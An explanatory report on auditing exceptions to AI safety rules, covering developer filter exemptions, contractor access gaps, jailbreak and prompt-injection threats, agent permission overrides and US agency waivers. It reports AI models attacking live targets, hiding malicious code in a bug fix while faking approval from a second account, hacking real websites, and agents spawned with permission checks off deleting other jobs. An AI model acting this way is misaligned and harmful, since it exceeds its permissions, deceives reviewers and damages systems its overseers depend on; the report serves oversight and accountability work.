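# Auditing how often and how well exceptions to AI safety rules are used

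## What counts as an exception, and what an audit of exceptions asks

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the governments that regulate them set safety rules for what those systems may do and what must happen before anyone uses them. A safeguard is a measure that blocks, limits or monitors what an AI system does, such as a filter on its answers, a required test, or a step where a person must approve an action. Many safety rules allow exceptions, which are authorised departures from the rule. An audit of exceptions examines how often people make them and whether they had good grounds. Officials already keep records of exceptions in other fields, such as wiretaps and emergency authorisations for medical products.

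A university laboratory developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, so its questions to an AI model can look much like those of someone who wants the pathogen for a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes how Claude Fable 5, a model the company offers to the general public, handles such questions. A classifier, which is a model that reads another model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous content, checks each request, and the system passes any request it flags to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many wrong blocks in order to release the model weeks or months sooner. Even after the company relaxed the filter in August 2026, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it, so the laboratory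 cannot do its job even though the safeguard works as its designers intended.

A better filter would solve only part of this problem, because the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Making a filter harder to trick can also make it block more harmless work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the rate of wrong blocks on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. An exception adds information the classifier lacks about who is asking, where they work and who supervises them. Exceptions may also improve security. Anthropic expects them to reduce the effort that goes into finding jailbreaks, because users with a legitimate need can apply for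 permission instead.

So the laboratory applies, and the developer grants it an exemption from the filter. An exemption is a standing permission that frees a named person, organisation or system from a safeguard. Programmes that give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards or more dangerous capabilities are called trusted access. Other safeguards may still apply to an exempt laboratory. Anthropic's policy requires that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and keeping logs, give equivalent assurance.

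Two other forms of exception are narrower. An override is a single act that lets something through a safeguard at the moment of use, as when a researcher in the laboratory approves a command that an AI agent would otherwise not run. A waiver is a responsible official's decision to excuse a particular case from a requirement. For instance, the developer's head of safety might let the laboratory try a new model before a required test is complete. All of these belong in an exception log, which records who used each exception, when, on whose authority, why and with what result.

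### Departures that are not exceptions

A violation is a departure from a rule without approval from anyone authorized to give it. Someone who steals the laboratory's API key (the code that identifies a customer's software to the model) and uses it to ask about weapons has no exception, although the model answers as if they did. Anthropic lists both stealing a key and winning approval as a trusted customer among the ways an attacker could exploit an exemption.

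Exceptions are harder to tell from violations when an approved laboratory goes beyond its permission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits each customer to the research in its approved application. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals, even an organisation approved for internal work commits a violation if it serves outside customers without explicit approval. An account with a valid permission can therefore produce both proper exceptions and violations. To separate them, a log needs to include the scope of the permission and some record of what the customer did, as well as the customer's name.

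A technical failure involves no decision. If a classifier goes down and the model answers harmful questions in the meantime, Anthropic regards this as somewhat like a period in which everyone has a working jailbreak, only worse. Such an outage belongs in an incident record. But if an engineer notices the outage and decides to keep the service running, and has the authority to do so, that decision is an exception and should appear in the log.

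Changing the rule is different again, because it alters what everyone may do. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's instructions and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests that the filter now lets through don't need permission, so the number of exceptions can fall after such a change even if nobody has become more careful about granting them. An auditor who compares two years has to know which version of the rule was in force in each. Some developers make that possible. Anthropic, for example, publishes successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for powerful models, with the changes marked.

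A company can reach the same result less visibly through how it interprets a rule. The Responsible Scaling Policy required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In 2025 Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It did not need a waiver to release the model under its own reading, but might have needed one under a stricter reading. Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's interpretation because the company published its reasoning. An interpretation that a company kept private would not show up in a count of waivers.

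### Kinds of exception to AI safety rules

Exemptions for customers, like the one the vaccine laboratory holds, are the most visible kind. They can greatly change what a user gets without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations but is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers also exempt their own staff. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy applied its deployment safeguards to employees as well as customers, but some employees cannot do their jobs under those safeguards. For example, testers judge how much a jailbreak reveals by comparing the answers it produces with those of a model without safeguards. Internal exemptions are easy to overlook because they may involve no contract or outside application.

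User overrides are likely to be far more numerous and far quicker. A user may approve dozens of an agent's actions in an afternoon, and the person granting the exception also wants the work finished.

Waivers concern requirements on the developer itself. Some of these come from a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its most capable models need before training, internal use or release. The Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. A company can waive part of its own framework, excusing itself from a rule it wrote. A government agency can also waive a legal requirement, such as a mandatory test. That decision is made outside the company and may fall under public-records law.

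### How often, and how well

An auditor can calculate the rate at which people use exceptions by dividing the number of exceptions used by the number of occasions on which the rule applied. Each kind of exception needs a different pair of numbers, and adding the counts together would make little sense.

| Kind of exception | What an auditor could count | A suitable denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a customer | Requests made under the exemption | All requests that the filter covers |
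| Exemption for internal work | Staff with unfiltered access | All staff with access to the model |
| Override by a user | Approvals of blocked actions | All actions that the system blocked |
| Waiver of a developer's framework | Requirements waived for a model | All requirements that applied to that model |
| Waiver of a government rule | Systems excused from a requirement | All systems subject to it |

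Judging how well people use exceptions requires a justification standard, which is the test an exception must meet to be proper, and a reviewer to apply it. Anthropic grants exemptions from its filter where a user's "legitimate business needs" require one. OpenAI asks that the research be legitimate, beneficial and authorised by the institution. Standards like these apply both to granting an exemption and to using it. The developer may have been right to exempt the vaccine laboratory even if the laboratory then misused the exemption. Honest reviewers can also disagree about how to apply words such as "legitimate". The choice of reviewer matters too, because an official who reviews their own approvals has a reason to find them sound. Under both companies' terms, the company can restrict or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

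An audit has to check both how often exceptions are used and whether they are proper. Suppose two developers each receive 100,000 requests that their biology filters cover. Developer A lets 10 through under exceptions, and a reviewer finds that all 10 were improper. Developer B lets 1,000 through, all of them proper. Only A gave dangerous help to users who should not have had it, but an audit that looked only at rates would make B seem a hundred times as lax, at 1% against 0.01%.

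Knowing only the reviewer's verdict is no better. B's exceptions could all be proper even if the 1,000 exceptions had come from only 2,000 requests. The filter would then be making an exception for half of all requests, and the developer ought to rewrite the rule even though no single exception was wrong. A high share of proper exceptions can also hide a large number of improper ones. If 2% of B's 1,000 exceptions were improper, there would be 20 of them, twice as many as A's, but the programme could still truthfully report a 98% success rate.

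### From authorisation to response

An audit comes late in a series of steps, and a fault in an early step limits what the later ones can achieve. First, someone with authority grants the exception and sets its limits. In the laboratory's case, this means establishing who the applicants are and what they intend to do. OpenAI's terms for biology customers also call for a named person to oversee the access.

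Next, a person or system has to record each use. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' "know your customer" checks to biosecurity, explains why the record should include both who the user is and what they do. Identity checks alone cannot detect gradual misuse, and monitoring cannot show who was responsible unless identities are verified. The paper therefore combines verified researchers and accountable institutions with screening of the model's outputs and analysis of users' behaviour over time.

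The number of exceptions depends on the unit being counted. If the laboratory makes 4,000 requests under one exemption, an auditor could report one exception or 4,000. The auditor then compares all or a sample of the entries with the justification standard, which is possible only if the evidence still exists. By default, Anthropic requires data to be retained for 30 days for its Mythos models. An auditor who arrives after two months may have to rely on whatever reason someone wrote in the log.

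Even a careful review covers only what the log contains. An unlogged exception is a departure from a rule that should have been logged but was not, so finding one takes evidence from elsewhere. An auditor might compare the log with the system's technical record of when the filter was off. Anthropic applies a similar idea to theft when it pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions.

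The last step is to respond by suspending the laboratory's access, narrowing its exemption or changing the rule. Deadlines help with this step. For example, OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic gives a designated officer 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could materially weaken its case that its safeguards are sufficient, including changes in how well its access controls work.

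### Too many exceptions, and too few

Drift is the gradual widening of an exception's use beyond the cases it was made for. It can make exceptions too common without anyone deciding that they should be. The laboratory might receive its exemption for one vaccine, use it the following year for a related virus, and later extend it to visiting collaborators. Each step looks reasonable compared with the one before, so a reviewer can see the change only by comparing the latest use with the original purpose.

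The opposite failure is that people who should use an exception are afraid to. If an official approves an exemption that ends badly, the log will show who approved it, but an official who refuses a good application may never hear of it again. Researchers may not apply if they expect an application to make others suspicious of them. A strict audit could make both problems worse.

There is some evidence of unmet need among AI users, though it concerns difficulty of access more than fear. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person who reports doing diabetes research complains that completely benign requests are blocked. Another complains that researchers in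 small laboratories, many of whom pay for personal accounts, cannot get the enterprise access they need. A few angry posts cannot show how common such cases are, and neither could an exception log, because a laboratory that never applied or gave up halfway has no entry. To find these cases, an auditor would need figures on applications, refusals and waiting times, along with a sample of the requests the filter blocked.

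## Exceptions that frontier AI developers make to their own safeguards

Frontier AI developers write most of the safety rules for their own models and decide who gets exceptions. Much of the public evidence about those decisions comes from Anthropic, which has described how it exempts customers from its filters and disclosed some serious failures in its controls.

### Exempting a customer from the filters

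In October 2024, before it had the filters, Anthropic described plans to grant exemptions through a system of tiered access. Staff would judge applicants on their general trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. The company called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a safeguard that makes up for relaxing another one.

The exemption system was running by May 2025. Anthropic staff manually vet each customer who claims a business need for an exemption. According to Anthropic, they check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies and how well it protects information. Anthropic then monitors how approved customers use the model, holds them to security requirements and watches for leaked API keys.

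These controls must meet the policy's test of equivalent assurance. As evidence that they do, Anthropic's public safeguards report points to a two-sentence passage on access controls that covers only the business need and the manual vetting. The report mentions the monitoring and the security requirements elsewhere but gives no results from either. Anthropic removed sensitive material before publication and may hold better evidence internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the public version whether the controls meet the test.

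Equivalence is a demanding standard because the classifiers are hard to get past. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the filter on the first question, only four answered all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours. The extracted answers were also usually less detailed than those of a model without safeguards, averaging 6.0 for detail on one question against 9.6 for the unprotected model. An exempt account bypasses the classifiers, so vetting and monitoring have to make misuse just as difficult.

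Anthropic's May 2025 report lists seven ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon, and it treats the abuse of an exemption as a separate threat from jailbreaks and theft of the model. The company judged such abuse unlikely because of its vetting and monitoring. It estimated that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available one day in every five to ten, or less often, but made no such estimate for exemptions.

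Someone could also misuse an exemption without the exempt customer doing anything wrong. An AI agent that browses the internet may read text planted by an attacker and follow the instructions in it (prompt injection). If the agent is exempt from the classifiers, the attacker can then use the model without those filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog about the company's disclosures, describes why Anthropic thinks an attacker is extremely unlikely to get serious help with a bioweapon this way. Anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents could use the same method to get free computing for ordinary work, and nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. This is some evidence that the method is hard, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker who needs only one exempt agent for a few weeks would fail.

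Monitoring exempt users requires keeping their data long enough to see a pattern. According to the same post, work towards a weapon may consist of requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic has caught several attacks made through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. This is one reason for Anthropic's 30-day retention period, which it wants to apply even to customers who had arranged for it to keep no data.

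The May 2025 report does not give the number of exempt customers or how many requests they make. Press and blog accounts of the company's August 2026 risk report give figures for contractors and for the monitoring of staff, but none for exempt customers. Without either number, an outsider cannot calculate even the simplest rate. Anthropic does publish regular counts in another sensitive area. It states on its transparency page that it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and it breaks the figure down by how it detected the material. It could publish a similar half-yearly figure for exemptions without naming any customer.

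### Trusted access for customers and testers

A developer can also build an exemption into a separate product, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. The security blog notes that access to Mythos 5 is by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. This arrangement makes exceptions harder to count, because when a Mythos customer sends a request that Fable 5 would have blocked, the product is working as designed and nothing marks the request as an exception. Published figures tend to describe the benefits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Glasswing found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month. That is a reason to have the programme, but it does not show how much of the access went to other purposes.

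Because OpenAI's biology programme ties access to an approved research project, an auditor could check a customer's requests against that project. Anthropic's published criteria from May 2025 are more about the customer's organisation than its project, so they would give an auditor less to check requests against.

Outside testers receive some of the widest exemptions because they need to learn what a model can do without safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a model acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, whose cyber classifiers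 were off. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

This is a rare example in which both the number of incidents and the total number of runs are public. About 8% of the runs led to action against a real target. The figure comes from one challenge under unusual conditions, so it is weak evidence about ordinary customers. But testing dangerous abilities is about as strong a reason for an exemption as a developer could have, so the incidents show that a proper reason doesn't guarantee a good result.

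According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company responded by asking every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's largest known failure in handling exceptions involved workers from outside vendors who had never applied for one. The company pays the vendors for these workers to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses their feedback in training. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first released a model with those classifiers, until April 2026.

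The Next Web, which gives the fullest press account, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges with the models, an average of about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a weapon, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

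The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received the suspicious conversations. The raw transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to search them deliberately.

Neither The Next Web nor the security blog identifies who applied the flag to contractors' traffic or how Anthropic discovered the mistake, so it is unclear what kind of failure this was. Someone had presumably authorised the flag as an exemption for employees. If a manager knowingly extended it to contractors, that was also an exception, and a badly judged one. If an engineer copied the setting without thinking, the gap was a technical failure rather than an exception. An exception log with an entry for each use of the flag would have exposed either mistake, since 50,000 outside workers would have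 stood out on a list of internal users.

In May 2025, the month the gap opened, Anthropic committed to keeping an inventory of where it had deployed its models and to testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. These checks might have caught the gap. But checks that work from a list of products miss any system left off the list, and Anthropic later admitted that its first risk report, published in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

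After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
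| Contractors deliberately testing the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about casual misuse but less so about a determined attacker. Anthropic noted that a job testing safeguards would have given an attacker the access they needed, and a tester's harmful questions look like part of the job. Staff did not read most of the testers' transcripts. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one in three chance of including any of them.

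The conversations' short length is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic argues that building a weapon takes sustained help over weeks or months. But a worker with thousands of exchanges could spread that help over many short conversations, and a check of single messages for harmful content could miss it. Anthropic makes much the same point when it argues for keeping customers' data longer. Grouping the transcripts by worker would be a better test.

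### A stolen key on the same platforms

Anthropic disclosed another incident involving contractors, separate from the missing filters. In April 2026, a few workers at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, which was running without the blocking biology classifiers.

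Nobody had authorised this, so it was a violation, not an exception. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. According to The Next Web, the company contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the route the same day. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them. The attackers did not get the model's weights (the files that make up the model), customer data or access to the company's core networks.

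Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on a weapon, but worries more that someone could have used the access to train a rival model on Mythos Preview's answers. Investigators had logs to review in this case, but without the filters they had to reconstruct what they could from raw transcripts.

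### Correcting the risk rating

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while the filters were still off for contractors. The company had rated the risk from its models' help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", but in August it judged that the risk in February had been "low".

The August report raised another rating by the same step, and that change received most of the attention. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. It made the biology correction because it had overlooked a system that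 its safeguards did not cover.

Outside scrutiny of the August report was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not cover the section on biological weapons. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

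Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 compare the misalignment section with internal documents, messages and code. The resulting review, which Anthropic published, described the section as largely faithful but criticized the company for fully redacting an informative incident when it could have released an abstracted version. The review acknowledged that an AI model reviewing its own developer is hardly independent, but it drew on far more internal material than METR's reviewers had.

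Anthropic concluded from the missing filters that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". As further evidence, thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases hacked real websites. The company noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. Even so, thezvi was slightly reassured by the report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit to them.

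### Departures from a whole framework

A developer can also depart from its own frontier safety framework, and here the public record consists mostly of changes to the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four places where it had not met the letter of its requirements:

- It finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
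- It replaced some of the placeholder tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It identified them afterwards and does not describe any official approving them in advance, so they were not waivers. In several cases it then changed the rule. It extended the deadline for evaluations from three months to six, and the new policy allowed for the fact that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. These changes may have been sensible, and a company that never admits a shortfall is not necessarily more careful. But the company that relaxed the rules had also written them, failed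 to meet them and judged how much the failures mattered.

Developers sometimes change a requirement before they have failed to meet it. On May 14, 2025, the same month it introduced its stronger protections, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its security standard had to withstand. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic therefore no longer needed a waiver if it failed to stop these insiders.

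Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It introduced published safety roadmaps and the risk reports that later revealed the missing filters. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the move to industry-wide recommendations to a collective action problem, in which a developer that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage while its competitors create the risk anyway. According to thezvi's summary, the recommendations include preventing any user from becoming significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and ensuring that theft of a model would not make one more likely, even if insiders help.

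An auditor can count a company's failure to meet its own requirement as an exception or a violation, but not its failure to follow a recommendation to the industry. Both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.4 have an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A clause that lets a developer relax a requirement because its rivals lack the same protection works as a waiver written in advance. One argument for such a clause is that a safeguard that only one company applies may do little for the world as a whole, but every company can then cite a rival's missing protections to justify relaxing its own. To audit the clause's use, a reviewer would need to know who decided that the condition had been met, on what evidence, and which protections the developer then dropped.

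Changing a threshold can have a similar effect. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for when a model counts as dangerous for developing new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It changed from a model that could "significantly help" such an effort to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. According to The Next Web, the August report found that the company's models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Whether they would have met the old one is open to interpretation. thezvi accepts that developers must be able to loosen rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher standard for doing so when a model is about to reach the threshold.

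Employees may see departures from safeguards that the company has not noticed or does not want to discuss. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which adds reporting channels, protects against retaliation, and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. The announcement does not say how many reports or inquiries the company has received. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff saw few problems or that they were afraid to raise them.

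### Users who turn off permission checks

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before taking an action that could do damage, and each approval is an override. Many agents also have a setting that turns these requests off. A user who chooses it grants one broad exemption instead of deciding on each action separately.

An incident at Anthropic shows how such an exemption can outlast the reasons for it. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Monitoring did not cover the employee's use or the additional agents, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted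 the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the checks.

When users do answer permission prompts, their approval rate is a poor measure of how careful they are. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the actions would be harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses only those ten approves 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A user who turned the prompts off at the start would have no approvals on record. A developer that reports an approval rate would therefore also need to report how much work ran without prompts and what happened after a sample of the approvals.

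Monitoring after the fact can fill part of this gap, depending on how much it covers. According to the same post, Anthropic checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents inside the company, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the lower rate, if a person or agent misbehaved in ten separate exchanges, the chance that the monitor examined any of them would be about 2%. Anthropic reports that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and that it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

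### What developers publish about their exceptions

Anthropic disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public about the exceptions discussed so far.

| Developer | Exception | What the developer has published |
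|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers exempt from classifiers | Vetting criteria and the kinds of monitoring it uses, with no count of customers or requests in its May 2025 report |
| Anthropic | Contractors who worked without biology filters | Dates, approximate numbers of people and exchanges, and the results of a later review |
| Anthropic | Agents used by its own staff | Monitoring rates and an account of one incident, with some weaknesses withheld |
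| Anthropic | Departures from its framework | Four shortfalls from its first year, successive versions of the policy, and its procedure for reporting noncompliance |
| OpenAI | Customers with trusted access for biology | Entry conditions, limits on use, and a 24-hour deadline for customers to report suspected misuse |

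## Waivers from government rules on AI

Some governments let their own officials waive safeguards on the government's use of AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, writes the rules for most agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply a set of safeguards to their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses. An agency can waive a safeguard, but it has to tell OMB and the public.

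In principle, this makes waivers easy to count, but hardly any had appeared by the deadline. Agencies far more often decided that a use of AI was not risky enough for the rules to apply.

### Uses that need safeguards

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, decisions about federal benefits and hiring for federal jobs. An official can overturn the presumption through what OMB calls a determination, which explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

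Before and during a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects how people will really use it;
- assess its likely impact, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it and a signature from the person accepting the risk;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
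- offer people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment.

Pilot programs are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where feasible. The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices.

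### What a waiver requires

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. A waiver requires a written risk assessment of the specific system and one of two grounds. The first is that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, which might be true of a system that must act instantly to prevent an accident. The second is that following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground leaves much more to the judgement of the officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

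In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) calls the impediment test broader and more permissive than the one in the Biden administration's 2024 memo, which M-25-21 replaced. But FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) quotes the same wording from the 2024 policy. Langevin also identifies the exemption for pilots as new, and this exemption probably matters more than the impediment test.

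The chief AI officer must keep a central record of waivers, certify each year that each one is still valid, and reassess it if the system or its context changes significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set April 3, 2026 as the deadline for publishing these summaries. If an agency keeps a use of AI secret, it must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

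This record is much fuller than the one outsiders have of Anthropic's exempt customers, though it does not have to include what happened while a safeguard was off. The memo requires the Defense Department to publish its waivers, but the department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so a reader could learn how many waivers it had granted without knowing how many uses the rules applied to.

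### Few waivers after the deadline

Agencies had given early signs that they did not expect to use waivers much. In autumn 2025, FedScoop, a government technology news site, found about 20 agency plans for complying with the memo. Most set out a waiver process, but none of the agencies reported approving a waiver. Four agencies, including the Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs, said they had found no AI use that needed one.

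After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories, and the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. The waiver excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work.

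The Energy Department had labelled this tool not high-impact, so it did not need the review or the waiver. The department may have granted the waiver first and changed the label later, or it may have applied the safeguards voluntarily and recorded the one it skipped. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. An auditor comparing the number of waivers with the number of high-impact uses should leave this waiver out, because the tool is not one of those uses.

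Agencies' inventories and statements showed a variety of other responses:

| Agency | What FedScoop found after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use; the agency said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Safeguard information for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| State | One high-impact use retired; no information about appeals for the other two |
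| NASA | One high-impact use, with its monitoring unfinished and its independent review not completed |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled; the one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled |
| General Services Administration | An inventory that did not give risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory and no response |

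The Environmental Protection Agency's remaining AI use is the hardest to reconcile with the rules. After April 3, an agency that had not completed a safeguard had to waive it or stop using the system. If the agency did neither, it was violating the rule, and the violation would not appear in a count of waivers.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), published 12 days after the deadline, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's combined file, found in August 2026 that for any given safeguard, about 71% of all 445 high-impact uses had no entry. Only 16 had an established appeal process. The 71% figure is weaker evidence of noncompliance than it seems, because agencies have to fill in these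 fields only for fully deployed systems and the 445 include others. An agency may also have done the work but left the field blank.

OMB's combined inventory does not give a total for waivers either. Its guidance includes no field for waivers, so a waiver appears only if an agency mentions it under the relevant safeguard, as the Energy Department did.

The 2024 rules also let agencies ask for more time, and agencies used this option heavily. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024) reports that 206 uses received one-year extensions. Some of the agencies struggling to meet the requirements in late 2024 probably still had not met them 16 months later, which makes the near absence of waivers more surprising.

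### Relabelling instead of waiving

A waiver removes only the safeguards it names, but a determination that a use is not high-impact removes all of them and is easier to make. The chief AI officer must personally approve a waiver, renew it every year and report it to OMB. Another official can make a determination by writing to the chief AI officer, who must give the document to OMB if asked. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish both determinations and waivers, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance provided a form and deadline only for waivers. OMB had asked for information about both in its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024).

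In the 2025 inventories that OMB combined, agencies classified 110 AI uses as "presumed high-impact" but found not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about a fifth of the 555 uses that agencies either labelled high-impact or had presumed to be. The share was much higher at the Department of Homeland Security, at 47%. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January the department had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but decided were not.

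One of the 46 was a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers find people to arrest or deport. Homeland Security reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that these addresses are not a principal basis for any decision. An official might well decide to detain someone on other grounds, but the address affects whether officers can find that person and whom they encounter when they arrive.

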